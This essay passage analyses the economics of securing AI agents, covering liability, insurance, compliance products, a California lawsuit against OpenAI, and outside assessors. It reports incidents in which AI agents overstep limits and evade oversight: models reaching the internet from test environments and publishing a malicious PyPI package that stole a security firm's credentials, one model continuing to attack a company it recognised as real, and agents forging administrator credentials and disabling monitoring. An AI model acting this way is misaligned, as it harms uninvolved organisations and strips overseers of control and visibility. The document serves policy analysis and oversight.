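Much of this harm may eventually cost the buyer money, because customers leave and business partners demand compensation. In the example, the buyer will purchase the product if it expects to bear 15% of other people's $2 million in losses, since that adds the missing $300,000. A large supplier with demanding customers may well bear that share without any new law. But this works only if the victims find out what happened and have some leverage over the company, and a stranger may have neither the knowledge nor the leverage.

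### Liability and insurance

Liability can make up the missing 15%. If victims trace half of their losses to the company and recover 30% of that half, the company pays 15% of the total, which is just enough to make the product worth buying.

But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the $2 million comes from a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million loss to other people. A startup with $1 million in assets could lose at most $1 million in court, so its expected liability is no more than $100,000 a year. Even after adding its own $200,000 of expected losses, the total is well below the product's price. Companies that could do far more damage than they could pay for therefore have the least reason to buy protection.

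On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

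The claim fits the externality problem well because it doesn't depend on a contract between the company and its victims. Taking away profits can also deter a company when nobody can put a price on the harm. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Courts are more willing to hold a company responsible for harm it could have foreseen, and after July 2026 developers can't easily call a similar break-in unforeseeable.

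But the suit was only weeks old in early December, and it concerns a developer's own tests. Even if California wins, the case wouldn't settle what an ordinary company owes when an agent it bought harms a third party.

Insurance could make buyers take other people's losses into account before anything goes wrong. An insurer that covered both kinds of loss in the example would save $2.2 million a year if the customer installed the product, so it could offer a discount larger than the product's $500,000 price. The insurer would first need to know that the product works, which is as hard for insurers as for buyers until they have years of claims from many customers to compare.

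Insurers can also decline the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company whose policy has such an exclusion may have to pay for the harm itself or buy separate cover. Insurance that does cover the harm can make customers less careful, unless the insurer checks that their security protections are switched on.

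### Agents that can defeat their surroundings

Most protective products rely on something the agent supposedly can't change. A gateway works only if traffic passes through it, an access product only if credentials are genuine, and a program on the agent's computer only if it keeps running. An agent good enough at hacking could make any of these conditions fail.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how close current models are to this. Its hardest test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate systems for managing office users, administrators and researchers, a dedicated computer for administrative work, and software on each machine that looks for attacks.

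AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models obtained a protected form of the main administrator's password for a company's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Obtaining it would give a model control of those systems. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's accounts.

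Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber test, in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra beat it in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer.

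The conditions in the table matter a great deal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of them, but the judgements about their effect are partly inference.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No security team, and no person or AI responding to alerts | Made the attack easier |
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Made the attack easier |
| A router error let the models pose as computers inside the network | Made the attack easier |
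| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Made the attack easier |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Probably made the attack easier |
| AISI had planted no weakness for the models to find | Made the attack harder |
| No human hacker guided the models | Made the attack harder |
| No employees to deceive and no neglected old systems | Probably made the attack harder |

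The router error in AISI's test let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside.

Twelve successes in twelve runs would normally suggest a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But all the runs attacked the same target, so that figure applies only to this network with this router. Most companies depend on cloud services and have quite different networks. Zorz notes that AISI expects better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance to improve the models' results.

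An agent may now have the skill to get around its restrictions, so buyers can no longer assume that it can't. The test doesn't suggest that a meeting assistant will break into its employer's systems unprompted, because AISI told the models to attack and switched off the safeguards that public users would face.

Agents have also gained the means to bypass security at the company running them, without anyone telling them to attack it. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a key that let them forge administrator credentials for an internal system. A product that only checks whether credentials are valid would have accepted credentials forged with that key. According to California's complaint, as reported by Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

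The best argument for the products is that AISI removed the people who are supposed to use them. A security team that receives an alert in the second hour of a 15-hour attack has time to disconnect the agent. Zero Energy had attack-detection software but no one to act on what it found. At Hugging Face, people were able to respond, and they stopped a real attack by hundreds of agents.

A customer can also place controls where the agent has no access. For example, the customer can send logs to a system with separate administrators and have the mail system block outside attachments even if the agent controls its own computer. The agent could still do harm, but it would have to defeat a second system before it could hide what it did to the first. The AISI runs cost $168 each, which suggests that a company with permission to use these models for defence could have them look for weaknesses in its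 own network more often than it could afford to hire people to do so.

### When the protection lets the attacker in

Security products often need more access than the agents they protect, and an attacker who takes over one gets that access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models were supposed to attack fictional companies. The models should have had no internet access, but an error left the connection open, and they got into the systems of three real organisations.

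In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

One of those systems belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages and checks them for malware. When the scanner installed Claude's package, the hidden code ran and sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Claude had not targeted the company or known it existed. The scanner was exposed because its job was to handle dangerous files and it had access to useful credentials while doing so.

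The exercises also show how one supplier's mistake can affect several customers. They took place in an environment run by Irregular, a security startup that tests AI models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The three developers blamed a misconfiguration involving the startup. Irregular said that this was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, and that it had no open issues. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular missed chances to prevent the incidents involving its models, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests or monitoring the logs as they ran.

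A product can also fail together with the agent if both use the same model. Suppose an agent obeys 2% of the malicious invites it reads, and a product that checks its actions misses 10% of attacks. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of the invites succeed. But if the checker misses 60% of the attacks that fool the agent, because they use the same model and the same text can mislead both, 1.2% succeed. That is six times as many, even though each model's overall failure rate is unchanged. These numbers are invented, and the documented evidence for joint failure is weaker than the evidence for attacks on the products themselves. Still, a buyer can't calculate a combined miss rate by multiplying two vendors' miss rates without knowing whether their products share a model.

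Vendors can fairly say that these are design faults customers can avoid. A scanner can open each package in a temporary environment with no credentials and no connection to the company's other systems. A discovery product can have permission to read settings but not to change them. A customer can choose a checker based on a different model, although models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses.

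PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically, which also supports the vendors. Without those systems, the package would probably have run on many more than 15 computers.

### Buying proof of compliance

A company may have to show a customer, an auditor or an insurer that it protects its agents. A contract with a security vendor is convenient proof, but it is weak evidence of how much risk remains. For example, a company can truthfully say on a questionnaire that it uses an AI firewall even if the filter covers only one of its seven agents, reports attacks without blocking them and sends the reports to a mailbox that nobody reads.

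Liability can make this problem worse. Suppose a filter costs $50,000 a year and prevents no harm, but helps a company argue in court that it took reasonable care, which cuts its expected liability by $100,000 a year. The company gains $50,000 a year, and its potential victims are worse off because they are less likely to be compensated.

Anderson described a related weakness in official security evaluations. A vendor that chooses and pays the laboratory certifying its product has a reason to pick the least demanding one. A buyer that mainly needs the certificate may not mind.

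Experts can mistake a written control for a working one too. In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false. A document describing the environment would have looked reassuring, but trying to open an outside website from the test machine could have revealed the problem in seconds.

There is still a good argument for requirements that companies can meet by buying something. Most of the security leaders in BCG's survey did not monitor or log their agents' activity. A rule that forced them to buy logging tools wouldn't stop every theft, but it would give investigators a record afterwards. The purchase can also give a security team its first budget and a staff member whose job includes agents.

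False reassurance also carries a legal risk. Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If courts accept arguments like that, a company could face a larger claim if it advertised protection that it never turned on.

Security requirements would do more good if they were based on results. For example, a company could plant 20 attacks every quarter and report how many its products blocked, how many produced an alert, and how long staff took to respond. A vendor can help a customer pass such a test, but buying a product isn't enough to pass it.

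### What commercial products contribute

The products can still be worth buying despite these limits. A company already using agents needs some way to remove excessive access and stop suspicious emails, and it can buy one within weeks, while a lawsuit or a new law may take years.

The market also attracts money and staff that public bodies and nonprofits would struggle to match. Irregular alone announced $80 million in funding, and its evaluations appear in OpenAI's published safety documents for several models. The UK government and Anthropic use Irregular's method for scoring risk.

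Security vendors can also sell to AI developers, as Irregular does, which partly addresses risks that begin in training. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of hacking tasks. In one set, which involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. On longer simulated attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. A developer can use such measurements to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike to help check OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in.

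When a developer buys protection, everyone who uses its models can benefit, so the cost per user may be small. But a vendor that depends on a few developers for its income may hesitate to tell them that a model is too dangerous to run. Expert vendors can also make basic errors. The startup that produced these measurements ran the environment from which models reached the open internet.

### What other safeguards can reach

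Other measures apply to decisions inside AI developers, and to victims who aren't anyone's customers.

| Measure | What it reaches that a customer's product doesn't | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | The developer's reasons for believing that a test or release is safe | The reasoning may rest on a false assumption |
| Outside assessors | Unreleased models, training data and internal decisions | The developer usually decides how much access they get |
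| Official inquiries | Evidence that a company would prefer to keep private | Officials may know much less than the company |
| Legal duties | Harm to strangers, and information that others need | Enforcement often comes after the harm |

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI might have claimed that the agents couldn't reach the internet and cited its sandbox tests as evidence. That claim would have been wrong, because the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. But a good safety case also has to explain what happens if a barrier fails. A reviewer who asked about this could have found that OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning didn't cover these tests. A customer's security product doesn't replace this review, because it plays no part in the decision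 to run the tests.

Outside assessors can check such an argument against what the developer's models and staff do. METR did this when it studied the July incident, and in October it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

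Anthropic's incidents show why that access matters. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, while a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic's training may have improved, but the company is cautious about the comparison because the exercises were different and there were only three incidents. An assessor who could run both models through the same situation many times would have a much better answer. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing a review by METR that would include all the transcripts and some ability to run the models.

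Officials can demand answers from a company that doesn't want to give them. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the break-in and sued the company about four months after it happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have jointly demanded transparency and accountability from the company. But outsiders may know little at the start. For example, the announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, while OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never meant to release.

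A duty to disclose incidents could prevent harm as well as punish it. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and by the next had found all three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.
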